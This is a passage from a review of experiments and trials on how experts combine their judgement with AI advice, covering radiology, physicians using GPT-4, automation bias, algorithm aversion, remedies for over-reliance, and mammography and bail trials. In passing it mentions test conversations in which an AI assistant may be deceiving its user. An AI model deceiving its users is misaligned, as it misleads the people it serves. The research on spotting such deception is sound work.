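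The averages are a poor guide to any single hospital or court. Sampling error explains almost none of the variation among the results (97.7% comes from other sources), and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of the rest. Whether the participants were experts made no significant difference, and neither did showing them the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. The pooled experiments also exclude every task that a person or an AI cannot do alone, and researchers may have picked tasks that are not much like real work.

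### Rare errors

A referee raised a more basic objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, after reading an earlier version that covered only 25 papers. The referee argued that institutions keep people involved in bail decisions and radiology because they fear rare, disastrous errors, and that average accuracy would not capture the benefit of avoiding them. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that this mattered and added a passage recommending measures that weight each error by its severity, but their pooled figures still measure average performance.

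The referee is right about what the average leaves out, but Bainbridge's account of operators watching for rare events gives reason to doubt that people catch the rare errors. Small experiments cannot settle this, because a researcher needs about 3,000 cases without a particular error to be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 1,000 cases.

Another referee objected to using "weak synergy" to mean that a person does better with AI than without it, since people also do better with Google or Word. Vaccaro and colleagues changed the term to "augmentation".

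### Radiologists with and without AI

When an expert and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the expert may have nothing to add, or may have something to add but combine it badly with the AI's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between these two explanations.

In one experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. Most of the radiologists were recruited through companies that read images remotely for American hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a research system trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It processed only the image, whereas radiologists normally also have the patient's history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

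The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. They moved a slider to show how likely each finding was and then said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing one group with AI to another without it would have taken a very large sample. Agarwal and colleagues instead had every radiologist work under all four conditions, in one of three versions of the experiment:

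- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients under every condition, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it.

Most of these findings have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore measured accuracy as agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, who assessed every patient using the image and the history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%.

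By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them the AI's probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Showing them the patient's history narrowed the gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4%.

So the radiologists had some useful private information, more than Grove and Meehl's count would suggest. But the gain is small, and part of it may arise because the specialists who set the standard had read the same history.

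The average effect of the AI was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with its output when it put the chance of a finding near zero, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. Those who had been unsure improved, while those who had been confident that a finding was absent got worse. In total, 48% of the radiologists improved.

### How the radiologists went wrong

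More information should not make a careful reasoner worse on average. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's estimates with and without AI, using a formula based on odds (the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent):

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

Someone who correctly combines the AI's evidence with their own gives both full weight, so *b* and *d* equal 1, and counts only what the AI's score adds to what they already know. In the version of the formula that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, meaning the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight and their own nearly full weight.

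This underweighting cannot explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still does better than one who doesn't adjust at all. The harm arose because radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's reading as an independent opinion, when it came from the same X-ray as their own.

Suppose 10% of patients have a finding. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% chance that the finding is present, while the AI estimates 30%. A radiologist who treats the AI's score as independent evidence will count it in favour of the finding, because 30% is well above 10%, and with the weights above will raise the estimate to 59%. But the AI's score already reflects the shadow. If patients who have the finding and a shadow like this usually score well above 30%, a score of 30% is evidence against the finding, and the radiologist should have lowered the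 estimate.

In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in this way, and the AI's output did make estimates worse in those readings. In about a quarter of readings, the same mistake would move the estimate in the right direction without overshooting, and estimates improved considerably. In the remaining half, estimates got slightly worse.

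This account of the errors is less certain than the finding that AI did not help on average. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister the estimation, and they chose this version of the formula because it fitted the data better than two alternatives. However, this version does reproduce the unusual pattern of harm from middling scores, which underweighting alone does not.

A central bank's economists could double count in the same way if they trained a model on their own data and then treated its forecast as independent confirmation. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to other experts who classify cases, but all their participants were radiologists.

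### Who should read which image

Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the AI's score to decide which cases go to a radiologist. They calculated the best division of cases between AI and radiologists for airspace opacity by valuing a radiologist's time at $10 a case and varying the assumed cost of a missed finding.

If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If misses are very expensive, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, in most of them without seeing the AI's output. The division that makes the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case compared with radiologists reading every case unaided. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone even at $10,000 a miss, and radiologists would read the rest with its help.

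The recommendation is based on the measured performance of each arrangement, so it would still hold if the formula for the radiologists' errors turned out to be wrong. A more practical problem is that the recommendation considers one finding at a time, and a chest X-ray can show many. If the AI clears the lungs but a radiologist still has to check the heart, the hospital saves little.

It also assumes that the radiologists' errors are permanent. They had seen 50 examples of the AI's output before they began, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether more training or experience would help. CheXpert dates from 2019, so the cut-offs would have to be recalculated for any newer system.

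### Physicians with GPT-4

Language models let physicians ask an AI adviser to defend a diagnosis or suggest the next test. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour in late 2023 to work through up to six written cases. Half could use only their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

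For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored all of this without knowing which group an answer came from. The percentages therefore measure the quality of the written reasoning as a whole, including the final diagnosis.

Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%.

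GPT-4's result without physicians still depended on human work, because Goh and colleagues had refined its instructions over several rounds. The physicians got no training, and eight of the 50 had never used a language model. GPT-4 also answered only the six cases, three times each, so the size of its lead over the physicians without AI is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

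Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the physicians may have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, and points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied the problem a year later in *From Tool to Teammate*, with 70 physicians and the same kinds of case and scoring. They customised GPT-4 to give its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. One group consulted the AI from the start, while the other answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

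| Trial | Model | Physicians | Physician alone | Physician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Customised GPT-4 | 27 | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | Customised GPT-4 | 43 | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% |

(Goh and colleagues' scores are medians and Everett and colleagues' are averages. *From Tool to Teammate*, a preprint, gives the AI's score as 90% in its summary and 87% in its results.)

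This time the AI clearly helped the physicians, whose scores rose by 7 to 10 points, but neither group did significantly better or worse than the AI alone. Everett and colleagues graded only 30 of the AI's answers, too few to conclude that the scores were equal.

The customised design may explain the improvement, but the two trials differ in other ways. Among Goh and colleagues' physicians, 16% used chatbots weekly, while 33% and 42% of Everett and colleagues' two groups used them frequently. Everett and colleagues also had no separate group without AI. Their 75% figure comes from the first answers of the physicians who later consulted it, so some of that group's gain could come from taking a second look at the case. On the final diagnosis and next steps, revising raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

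In the physician-first version, the physician pasted the case and their own answers into the system together. Everett and colleagues had instructed the system to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in the transcripts the answers seemed to influence its analysis anyway. A physician who took the resulting agreement as independent confirmation would make the same mistake as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists.

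Results on other tasks are mixed. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians, half of them with GPT-4, worked through five cases about how to manage a patient. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians given a language model's standard advice on radiology cases did 5 points better than those without it, and those given a list of possible diagnoses did 2.5 points better, but either difference could be due to chance.

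People who know less seem to gain more from AI help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case the figures were 85% and zero. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that junior doctors scored below blood specialists at first, but not significantly below them once both groups had seen a model's suggestions. With only seven doctors at each level and five cases, the study could easily have missed a real difference. If the levelling is real, it would help clinics without a specialist, but it also suggests that the specialists' extra knowledge added little once everyone had the same suggestions.

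Goh and colleagues, Everett and colleagues and the trial on managing patients all tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so their scores for AI alone are out of date in 2026. A better model would presumably score higher alone, but the physicians using it might not improve as much, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did badly when the AI was the stronger of the two.

### What a written case leaves out

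Goh and colleagues adapted their cases from real patients. Clinicians had already taken the history, examined the patient and selected what to write down. The researchers left out cases that were too simple or extremely rare, and replaced giveaway terms with plain descriptions such as "purple, red, lacy rash". Giving everyone the same facts makes the comparison fair, but it also removes most of the physician's private information, such as what they would learn by asking another question or noticing that the patient is short of breath.

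Written cases therefore probably understate what a physician adds, and they give the AI facts that it would otherwise have to gather. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their 92% result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

The participants in the radiology experiment do not seem to have been careless, even though nobody in these experiments could harm a patient or face a lawsuit. They were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same images for real patients, and a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But fear of a lawsuit could still change whether a radiologist follows the AI or overrides it, and a $120 bonus does little to reproduce that fear.

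An hour is also too short for people to learn which cases an AI tends to get wrong, particularly if they aren't told the right answers as they go. Practice with chatbots in general may help. Among physicians in Goh and colleagues' study who used chatbots more than once a month, those with GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it, but the interval runs from −7 to 16. Trials with real patients can last long enough for people to learn, but they have other problems.

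In principle, researchers could test rate-setting in the same way, by giving economists the data from a past month and asking a panel of former policymakers to grade their decisions. But the scores would measure agreement with the panel, so an economist who saw something the panel had missed would be marked down for it. Forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happened. The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues include some on demand forecasting, which MIT Sloan lists among the tasks where people with AI often did worse than AI alone.

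A language model tested on past economic data may also have learned from its training data what happened next. Goh and colleagues avoided this problem by using medical cases that had never been published, but researchers cannot do the same with the American economy of 2008 because its history is already public.

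## Experiments on why people over-rely on AI and what reduces it

The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial scored almost the same with GPT-4 as without it. They may have ignored good suggestions, followed bad ones, or both, but we can't tell which from an average score. To find out, researchers deliberately give people wrong advice and record how it affects their answers.

### Counting the switches

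In the usual design, a person answers before and after seeing the AI's answer, as in Campagner and colleagues' framework, and the researcher makes sure that some of the AI's answers are wrong. The advice helped if the person switches from wrong to right, and did harm if they switch from right to wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe two rates that separate these effects. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

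Counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't show whether they agree when it is right or when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two doctors each agree with it on 80. The first agrees on the 80 cases the AI got right and disagrees on the rest, so is right on all 100. The second agrees on 60 of the cases the AI got right and on all 20 of its mistakes, so is right on only 60.

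How often people switch to the AI's answer is also, by itself, a poor measure of over-reliance. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with the AI on 499 images and switched to its answer on 395 of them, and 379 of those 395 final diagnoses were right. When they rejected the AI's answer, they were right 33 times out of 104. They also changed 46 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's output, but in 33 of those cases the AI had given the same right answer, so they were not following wrong advice.

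Researchers can't tell whether AI advice caused a mistake unless they record the person's answer before showing the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a trainee in breast imaging as showing automation bias whenever the trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake unaided.

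Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output has a drawback, since committing to an answer may make them slower to change their minds. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first. In clinics that show the AI's output from the start, over-reliance could be worse than these studies suggest.

### Wrong scores on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

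| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps in the table overstate the harm from wrong advice, because right suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. Still, if the images were equally hard, radiologists who ignored the system would have scored about the same in both columns. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions to rate an image as more suspicious than it was. In a screening programme, that would lead to needless further tests.

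Wrong suggestions on three images in ten would be a high error rate for a product that a hospital had chosen to buy. Radiologists who encountered that many errors in practice might learn to distrust the system, or they might, as in this study, have no way of finding out that the suggestions were wrong.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a later pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers first examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, examined the same ones with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers' eyes paused slightly less often and for slightly less time on these images when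 they used the tool.

The absence of a mark therefore also works as advice, and perhaps the most dangerous kind, because readers then miss the same cancers as the software. False alarms did not do the same harm. When the tool wrongly marked healthy women, readers made the right call 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. The tool scores each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100, six of the ten readers marked something for recall without the tool, and only two did with it.

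The unaided round always came first, so something other than the tool could have caused some of the change. The researchers also chose the cases so that the tool was wrong on 28 of the 60, a far higher error rate than a clinic would see.

Results on false alarms differ between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI flagged a harmless feature, the share of scans inexperienced readers rated as normal dropped from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, but they are consistent with Dratsch and colleagues' result for suggestions that were too high.

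### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model's wrong diagnosis comes with a fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond to wrong advice from a model. According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Veeva, the plan was to enrol 44 doctors registered in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using ChatGPT or a similar model. Graders were not to know which group an answer came from.

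The doctors worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that the first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The newsletter calls this a 14-point reduction, although the averages differ by 11.6 points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group scored about 23 points lower on the other three.

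Patel attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had the AI. The trial compares good advice with bad, and it shows that a training course and the freedom to reject the AI's suggestions were not enough to protect doctors from the faulty ones. It cannot show that doctors given faulty suggestions did worse than they would have done alone. It also does not show that training is useless, as the newsletter implies, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

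### Sending hard questions to people

Deferral assumes that people can correct the AI on cases that are hard for it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using questions from nine sources that ranged from graduate-level science to conversations in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. They had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times, took its most common answer and selected the questions on which it was least confident. On 122 of these, they compared people working alone with others who saw the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each.

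| | Questions | People alone: right | People shown the AI's top two answers: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| **All** | **122** | **28.4%** | **38.3%** |

The AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance (the interval runs from −2.2 to 12.7). People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

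If all 122 questions had gone to people working alone, they would have got about 15 right that the AI got wrong, and about 26 wrong that the AI got right. With the AI's suggestions on screen, those figures would have been about 19 and 18, making people about as accurate as the AI alone, which got 37.7% of these questions right. Low confidence identified questions that were hard for both people and the AI, rather than those that people could get right and the AI could not.

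Always choosing the better of the AI's answer and the assisted person's would have raised the result to 53%, but nobody knew in advance which to choose.

The pattern that Xu and colleagues call over-reliance is over-reliance in the sense that people followed wrong advice, but the wrong advice did not lower accuracy, since most of these people would have been wrong anyway. The second suggestion was sometimes right when the first was wrong, although people tended to fix on the first. Every participant was a layperson recruited online, and many of the questions call for specialist training. Radiologists might do much better when they are sent the images that are hard for their own software. Participants could also search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so those working "alone" may have had some help from AI.

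The researchers tried a second kind of help, in which the model split each question into parts, people worked on the parts where its confidence was lowest, and the model assembled a final answer. People's accuracy barely changed on the questions the model had got wrong. On those it had got right, accuracy was 7.7 points lower than for people alone, though this too could be chance. The method failed completely on the conversations with a possibly deceptive assistant, because the model divided up the subject of the chat, such as gardening, and nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

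### Refusing good advice

People also reject machines that perform better than they do. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. In their experiments, people who had seen a formula make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave a person's mistakes more easily than the formula's.

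In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found that 23 experienced quiz tournament players rejected good AI advice more often than they were harmed by bad advice. The players formed teams, agreed on an answer, and then saw two AI teammates' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, before choosing a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the rate of missed good advice was 3.9% and the rate of harmful advice was 1.7%. The teams with AI still did better than either the players or the AI alone.

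When one AI teammate repeated the team's wrong answer, the players failed to adopt a correct one 64.5% of the time. They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, much as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did with a score from the same X-ray. Stronger teams were especially prone to this.

Although the same players were too suspicious of AI answers they could read, they trusted an AI too much when they had to decide in advance whether it could answer for them. They could mute an AI teammate that kept getting things wrong, but 73% of the time they did so later than would have been best.

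Quiz players risk only points, but in several of the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, doctors who answered before seeing the advice also rejected good advice more often than they followed bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, who saw the suggestion while reading the images, followed bad advice much more often than they rejected good advice. Timing may explain part of this difference, but it cannot explain all of it, because the readers in Chen's pilot study had seen the images unaided six weeks earlier and still missed more cancers with the tool.

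### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people spot bad AI advice by exposing the bad reasons behind it. Crowdworkers used an AI about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable and answering questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI than without it, but explanations didn't improve their results further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

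The best evidence from experts looks more encouraging at first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The group given a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than the group given a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The paper concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

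The study's figures on wrong advice do not support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the bare version 30.6%. The AI's step-by-step diagnoses were also correct more often, at 80% against 75%. When the researchers kept only cases where every version was equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant, although dropping cases also made an effect harder to detect.

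The remaining group got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. Doctors are taught to list alternatives like this so that they don't settle on an answer too soon. Yet when the first diagnosis was wrong, the doctors in this group adopted it 63% or 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was sound. The study had only 20 cases, so these rates are based on a few wrong diagnoses.

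*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also tested whether showing physicians the model's reasoning would protect them from its errors. Physicians who had seen a misleading answer from the model did no better once they could read the reasoning behind it.

The content of an explanation may matter more than its presence. Gor and colleagues report that quiz players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues in the question. Players can check such clues, just as a radiologist can check a claim about the upper left lung. But the players also trusted explanations because of features that had little to do with whether the answer was right, such as quotations.

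### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with 199 crowdworkers, who had to change an ingredient to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People liked the most effective versions least. Those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the designs.

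Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, along with second opinions, among the few remedies with positive results. Those results come almost entirely from lay participants, who had little at stake. A tired clinician with a full list of patients could type the first answer that came to mind and then accept the AI's.

Everett and colleagues' trial is the closest test on physicians. Those who answered first ended up with slightly lower scores than those who consulted the AI from the start. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show whether answering first protects doctors from bad advice. It gives no sign that answering first improves their work overall. And if a first answer makes people cling to their view, as the quiz players did, cognitive forcing will lead them to reject some good advice as well as some bad.

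### Showing the AI's confidence

In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output as one way to reduce automation bias. But in a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw such probabilities. Raees and Papangelis also list displays of AI uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect.

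Showing an AI's confidence can only help if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the conversations with possibly deceptive assistants, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling the confidence scores cannot fix this. When Gor and colleagues' quiz teams disagreed with an AI, choosing by its stated confidence also did little better than chance. One AI teammate was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine is carbon, while another was 87% confident of the right answer, nitrogen.

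### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another proposal, evaluative AI, has the system set out the evidence for and against each possibility and leave the conclusion to the person, so there is no answer to copy. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. In the study, 208 crowdworkers checked factual claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two source documents available. Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right.

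That result shows what people found useful but doesn't measure how well they judged, and the verdict was on screen the whole time. In a small pilot, participants who had to decide whether a claim was true often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore changed the task to deciding whether to use the AI's prediction, and added a time limit.

Putting the documents on the same screen probably mattered. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people opened the links in a language model's answer only 22% to 28% of the time. The closest result for experts comes from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists became slightly more accurate when they saw the patient's history, which came without a suggested diagnosis. But no AI had selected that history, and an AI that chooses which facts to show could steer a doctor towards a diagnosis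 without naming it.

### Practice with feedback

Most experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI is likely to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

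When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g of −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate is based on only 24 results from ten papers. Feedback could plausibly explain the difference, because people can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out how the cases ended. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten papers could explain it.

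The share of wrong answers from Gor and colleagues' quiz teams fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. The teams may have improved with practice, but the tournaments ended with knockout matches, so the share may have fallen because weaker teams were eliminated.

Feedback may not be enough to correct physicians' over-reliance on AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had sorted into those highly sensitive to a drug and those barely sensitive to it. The sorting was wrong, and the physicians could have worked this out from the results of each treatment, but they struggled to. In one of the two experiments, the drug worked moderately well for everybody, so a "sensitive" patient who recovered and an "insensitive" one who did not would both have seemed to confirm the AI's label.

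### What has worked on experts

None of these remedies has yet been shown to stop experts from following wrong advice. The best result in a randomised trial was for step-by-step explanations, which made radiologists more accurate but did not reduce how often they followed wrong diagnoses. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance in crowdworkers, but it is not yet known whether it does so in doctors. The case for showing evidence without a verdict rests on what laypeople said they found useful. The evidence on feedback consists of a promising correlation and a discouraging experiment with physicians. Confidence displays have done little for experts or laypeople.

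Dratsch also suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions, which is a proposal and not a finding.

A rate-setting committee could adopt cognitive forcing immediately by having each member write down a preferred rate before seeing the model's. This would take almost no effort and would leave a record of who changed their mind. Feedback is much harder to supply, because a central banker waits a year or more for the inflation figure, while a quiz player learns the answer within a minute.

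## Randomised trials in clinics, courts and child protection

In the laboratory experiments, a wrong answer harmed nobody. In a randomised field trial, researchers randomly choose which real patients, defendants or families get a decision made with AI, then follow what happens to them. Such trials can show whether AI changes outcomes under ordinary working conditions. They seldom include a group for which the AI decides alone, because courts and clinics rarely allow it. Most can therefore show whether experts do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether experts with AI also do better than AI alone (complementarity).

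### Mammography in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested software that scored each mammogram to determine whether one radiologist or two would read it, and that also helped them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two radiologists without AI. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded the trial.

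| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an early analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

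The trial's main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. If the single radiologist had been missing cancers that a second would have caught, many of those cancers would have been diagnosed in this period. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than the rate without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI arrangement met the standard because the upper limit was below 1.20.

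That result doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University announced the results in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower by about 11 women in a group of 53,000, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Gommers was more careful. AJMC, a health-care news outlet, quoted her as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

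The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused symptoms. Finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second leads to needless treatment. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, doesn't distinguish between them because it rises with every extra cancer found, dangerous or not.

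The expert panel believes the benefit is real, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues' figures give this some support, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would settle the question, but that takes many years.

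### Bail in Wisconsin

When police arrest someone in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on nine factors covering criminal history and age, scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A set of rules then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

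Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyse their own trial of this system in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Kosuke Imai and other members of the team had first examined the trial data in 2023. The judge saw the assessment only at randomly selected hearings. The researchers could calculate the recommendation for the other hearings too, so they could count how often the judge disagreed with it in both groups.

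| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Seeing the assessment raised the judge's agreement with it from 70% to 76%. The share of people who had to post cash was 25% without the assessment and 26% with it. When the judge overrode a recommendation, the decision was usually more lenient.

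To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers needed to know what each arrestee would have done on a signature bond. They could not observe this for those who had to post cash. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a judge jailed every doubtful defendant, those released would have an excellent record, but the data would not show how many people had been jailed unnecessarily.

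Randomisation gets around part of the problem. Suppose that a judge sees 1,000 arrestees without the assessment and 1,000 with it, and gives 750 in each group a signature bond. In the first group, 600 of the 750 return to court and 150 don't. In the second, 610 return and 140 don't. Let *N* be the number in each group who would have returned if everyone had received a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance formed them. The judge's mistakes are then:

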